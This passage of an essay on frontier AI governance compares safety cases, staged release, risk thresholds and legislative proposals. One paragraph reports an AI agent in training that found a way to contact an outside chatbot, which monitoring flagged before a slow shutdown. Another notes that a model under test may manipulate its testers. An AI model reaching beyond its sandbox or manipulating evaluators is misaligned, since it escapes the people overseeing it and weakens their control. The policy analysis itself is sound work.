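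OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured safety arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone outside the training team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause the run if new evidence undermines the case.

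OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models from research through staff use to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. This is similar in spirit to requiring a bounded upper estimate, since missing evidence counts against going ahead. But the decision rests on reviewers' judgement, not on a ceiling for the probability of catastrophe. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards before crossing agreed limits on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

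In November 2026, Amodei put risk assessments first among five principles for US legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He is right, so an upper estimate should be for a particular plan and not for AI in general. He thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, but "very small" isn't a figure that anyone can check. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Requiring a bounded upper estimate would put a much heavier burden on developers, who would have to stop unless they could show that their plans were safe enough.

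Other proposals give governments more power without limiting the acceptable probability of harm. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. A later draft, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), set a severity threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This threshold doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

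OpenAI's proposal for US legislation reverses the requirement in one respect, because missing evidence would favour release. A government body would have to evaluate each leading model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress has yet to act on any of this, and federal legislation has largely stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control in January.

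The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a bounded upper estimate. Companies that sign it define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and say which levels they will accept. They must include a safety margin for the limits of their assessments and safeguards, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The margin partly serves the purpose of an upper estimate, but companies choose their own levels and may describe a risk in words instead of numbers.

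None of these rules requires an upper estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies set numerical limits on risk and use them to decide which capabilities call for safeguards. It advises against basing release decisions mainly on risk estimates, because the estimates aren't yet reliable enough.

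### Rules between a best guess and a full bound

Under staged acceptance, a developer needs an upper estimate of the risk only for the next step, such as letting staff use a model, and agrees beforehand which findings would make her stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. The risks allowed at each stage have to add up to less than the break-even probability, or the repetition problem returns.

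A stopping condition also has to work quickly. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the training job ran for two and a half hours before anybody stopped it. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order.

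Proceeding in stages helps only if a failure at an early stage is survivable. Häggström points out that testing a model already means deploying it to the testers, who may be open to manipulation. He adds that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. Nobody knows in advance which model will be the dangerous one, so he would treat the next one as if it were that one.

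A second possibility is to raise the standard of proof with the stakes, as courts do when they require more evidence to convict someone of a crime than to find that they owe money. A careful best guess might be enough for a model that could do at most a few million dollars of damage. A model that could plausibly cause 50 deaths might need independent tests, and one that could plausibly lead to extinction might need a full upper estimate. This would give developers a reason to understate what their models could do, so outsiders would have to decide which standard applies to each model.

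The requirement is fairest if it applies to delay as well as to building. Those who want to launch and those who want to wait would each give an upper estimate of the risk from their choice, using the same definition of catastrophe, end date and confidence level. The estimate for waiting would account for what rivals might do and how likely the pause is to become permanent. Often neither side will be able to meet this standard. The decision then has to rest on a mean estimate with published weights, or on which option is easier to reverse. The more reversible option is usually a pause with a fixed end date, unless a less careful rival is likely to launch before the pause ends.
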